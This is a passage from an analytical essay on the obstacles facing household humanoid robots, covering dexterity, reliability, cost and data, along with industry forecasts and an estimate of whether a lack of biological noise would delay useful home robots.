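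The evidence for this obstacle is mixed. π0.7 folds laundry and makes espresso with simple two-fingered grippers, so many household tasks do not need a humanlike hand. Information about force does help with precise insertion. To judge whether a pin was in its hole, the agents in *ENPIRE* settled on a rule that combined camera images with the gripper's height and estimates of force. The person who set the key-turning challenge called it "a crazy hard precision skill especially without any force sensing". A robot from Physical Intelligence did turn a key, but about five times more slowly than a person, and nobody has shown that it could open a different lock.

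**Reliability.** Small error rates add up over a long task. If a robot handles each dish correctly 99% of the time, it will load 30 dishes without a mistake only 74% of the time (0.99³⁰). To load 30 dishes without a mistake 99% of the time, it would have to handle each one correctly about 99.97% of the time. A robot can reduce this problem by recovering from its mistakes, which is one reason to count retries, but it cannot recover from some mistakes, such as breaking a plate.

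Rivière and Denain think per-task reliability matters less in homes than in factories. They estimate that a robot able to fold laundry and clean with more than 90% reliability would have a large market even at around $20,000.

Rivière and Denain call failure on unfamiliar tasks the main bottleneck. Most demonstrations use a robot that its developers trained for one task in one place. That can be enough for a warehouse, which a company can design around its robots, but a household would not want to retrain its robot after buying new pans.

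**Batteries and cost.** The best four-legged robots run for about two hours on a charge, and humanoids also run for only a few hours. Humanoid prices range from $13,500 for a small Unitree model to $130,000 for one made by Figure. Rivière and Denain put the average cost of a professional cleaner's visit at $175. At that rate, a $20,000 robot that replaced a weekly visit would pay for itself in a little over two years, and a $130,000 robot in about 14.

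*These Humanoid Robots Will Bring Clarity to All the Hype* (Black, 2026) reports that Agility's latest robots charge faster and work longer between charges, but their high cost still limits sales. McKinsey's *Humanoid robots* lists four things manufacturers need before large-scale deployment: safety systems that let robots work without fences, long periods of uninterrupted operation, greater dexterity and mobility, and much lower costs.

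These obstacles overlap. A robot with better touch might need less data to learn to grip, and one that handled unfamiliar objects well would also be more reliable. Failure on unfamiliar tasks could itself have several causes, so engineers cannot decide what to fix first from this list alone.

### Whether more data would be enough

Some roboticists reject the premise that robots mainly need more data. *Media Monitor* reports that Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics calls this premise fundamentally flawed. He thinks it is easy to make a robot look like a person but much harder to make it move like one. The AI researcher Yann LeCun argues that the methods that worked for language do not work for robotics. In January he said that none of the companies building humanoids has any idea how to make them smart enough to be useful.

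The evidence since then supports a middle position. Broad training clearly helps. Rivière and Denain describe a Toyota Research Institute study, with 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated trials, in which a broadly pretrained model did as well as or better than single-task specialists on nearly all tasks. π0.7 succeeds on most of the unfamiliar tasks its developers tested, so MIT Technology Review's judgement that today's robots are highly likely to fail on anything outside their training data is too strong for that model.

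But more data did not help on its own. Ai and colleagues trained versions of π0.7 to fold laundry on the best 30%, 50%, 80% and 100% of their demonstrations. When the model also received labels for each demonstration's speed and quality, it kept improving as the data grew. Without the labels, it could get worse with more data, because it could not distinguish good folding from bad. Hurst and LeCun are right that scale alone is not enough, but here adding fairly simple labels made the extra data useful.

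Of these critics, LeCun and Hurst would be the most likely to name a missing biological ingredient, and Hurst's point about movement comes closest to a claim about bodies. Neither mentions noise in the objections *Media Monitor* reports.

### What the forecasts say

Forecasts for humanoid robots range from this year to mid-century, partly because they concern different milestones. Prof G Media's *Why Tech Is Irrationally Obsessed With Humanoid Robots* collects several optimistic forecasts, and *Humanoidalne roboty wejdą do domów w USA* (2026), from the Polish financial news site Money.pl, gives a longer range.

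| Who | Forecast | When made or reported |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, Tesla | Optimus robots in Tesla's factories by 2025, and made for other companies by 2026 | 2024 |
| Jensen Huang, NVIDIA | Humanoids match human-level ability "this year" | January 2026 |
| Cathie Wood, ARK Invest | Humanoids will "transform" home life by 2028 | July 2026 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | Public sales of Optimus possible by the end of 2027 | October 2026 |
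| Jonathan Hurst, Agility Robotics | 10 years before robots do useful work in homes | October 2026 |
| Money.pl | Humanoid home robots enter the US market in five to 15 years | November 2026 |
| Morgan Stanley | Nearly 1 billion humanoids by 2050 | October 2026 |

The earliest of these has largely failed. By the middle of 2026, according to Prof G Media, no humanoid was doing meaningful work in Tesla's factories, and Tesla had delivered none to other companies. Huang's forecast has less than a month left, and neither π0.7 nor the robots at RoboCup come close to fulfilling it. Both men run companies that would profit from a robot boom. Hurst's company sells humanoids too, so he has no obvious commercial reason to be pessimistic.

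Not every independent observer expects a long wait. *Humanoid robots are coming—sooner than you think* (2026), a briefing The Economist published in November, suggests that the robots may go first to homes. But Hurst, and Rivière and Denain, expect homes to be among the harder places for robots to work.

None of these forecasts comes with a probability, so they are hard to combine or to score afterwards. "Enter the market" is also a much weaker milestone than "do useful work", since 1X already sells a home robot that depends on remote operators. Together, the forecasts leave the arrival of useful household robots uncertain by at least a decade, and any effect of noise has to be compared with that uncertainty.

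### Testing the fourth premise

If a lack of noise were holding robots back, roboticists would probably say so, robots with noise would succeed where robots without it fail, and adding lifelike noise would bring large gains.

Roboticists and analysts do not list a lack of noise among the obstacles. Rivière and Denain emphasise unfamiliar settings, and McKinsey lists safety, uptime, dexterity and cost. Gao and colleagues, in their survey of AI for physical machines, attribute the difficulty to incomplete information, the need to respond in real time, the cost of real experience, and changes in tasks, environments and bodies. They mention noise only as a flaw in sensor readings. In *ENPIRE*, unpredictable physics made the task harder.

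Roboticists' silence about noise is only moderate evidence that it isn't a bottleneck, because a whole field can overlook something. If they would miss a real noise bottleneck half the time, their silence roughly halves the odds that one exists. But they are less likely to have overlooked noise than most other biological features, since they already add it when training robots and can increase it by changing one line of code.

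A lack of noise might still cause one of the obstacles that roboticists name, such as failure on unfamiliar tasks. The experiments on π0.7 do not rule this out, but they point to other causes. Every version of the model started its actions from the same kind of random numbers, so differences in noise cannot explain why varied data and quality labels mattered so much.

The other two predictions also fail on current evidence. Pan and colleagues found that a policy using no random numbers when it ran performed about as well as one that used them. Noise modelled on babies' movements gave simulated learners only a marginal advantage. Neither result rules out a benefit from physical noise in a real robot.

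Robots have also improved quickly without any change in where their noise comes from. If a lack of biological noise were already holding them back, better data, hardware and training should have achieved little. That lack might still become an obstacle later, perhaps when robots approach the skill of a surgeon or gymnast, but it would delay only the most capable robots. Noise could also matter indirectly, if chips that use their own physical noise extended battery life.

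### Carrying the judgement into a forecast

Someone who is unsure whether noise is a bottleneck can still estimate how much it should change a forecast:

expected delay = probability that noise is a bottleneck × delay if it is

The probability is the product of the probabilities of each step in the argument, because every step has to hold. It is close to zero on the variability reading, since a program can generate a robot's random numbers with very little computation. Nearly all of the probability therefore comes from the hardware reading. The following figures are illustrative guesses.

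- The chance that skilled movement needs physical noise, and that computed numbers will not do: 10%.
- If so, the chance that robots lack this noise and that engineers cannot easily build it in: 50%.
- If both are true, the chance that the lack holds robots back more than every other obstacle does: 40%.

Multiplying these gives 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.02, or 2%. If the delay would be 10 years, the expected delay is 0.2 years, or about two and a half months.

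| Illustrative view | Probability | Delay if true | Expected delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise is very unlikely to matter | 0.5% | 5 years | 9 days |
| The guesses above | 2% | 10 years | 2.4 months |
| The hardware reading is quite plausible | 15% | 10 years | 1.5 years |
| For comparison: too little varied data | 50% | 5 years | 2.5 years |

The delay should count only the time that noise adds after engineers have solved every other problem. Suppose the other problems will take 10 years, as Hurst's estimate for homes suggests, and learning to supply the right noise would take four. If engineers start on noise now, it causes no delay, but if they discover the problem only after the other work is done, it adds four years. A 10-year delay therefore requires a problem that is both very hard to solve and discovered late.

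The expected delay of about two and a half months is an average of two very different cases. On the guesses above, there is a 98% chance of no delay and a 2% chance of a 10-year delay. Suppose a forecaster who hasn't considered noise gives a 50% chance that robots will do useful housework by 2036. With a 10-year delay, robots could meet that date only if they would otherwise have been ready by 2026, which they are not. Accounting for noise therefore lowers the chance to 0.98 × 50%, or 49%.

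Two findings would justify a much higher figure. One is a clear advantage for fresh physical noise in the robot-arm experiment proposed in the previous section. The other is that robots' performance on unfamiliar tasks stalls for a long time despite more varied data and better hands, then improves when engineers give them noisier bodies.
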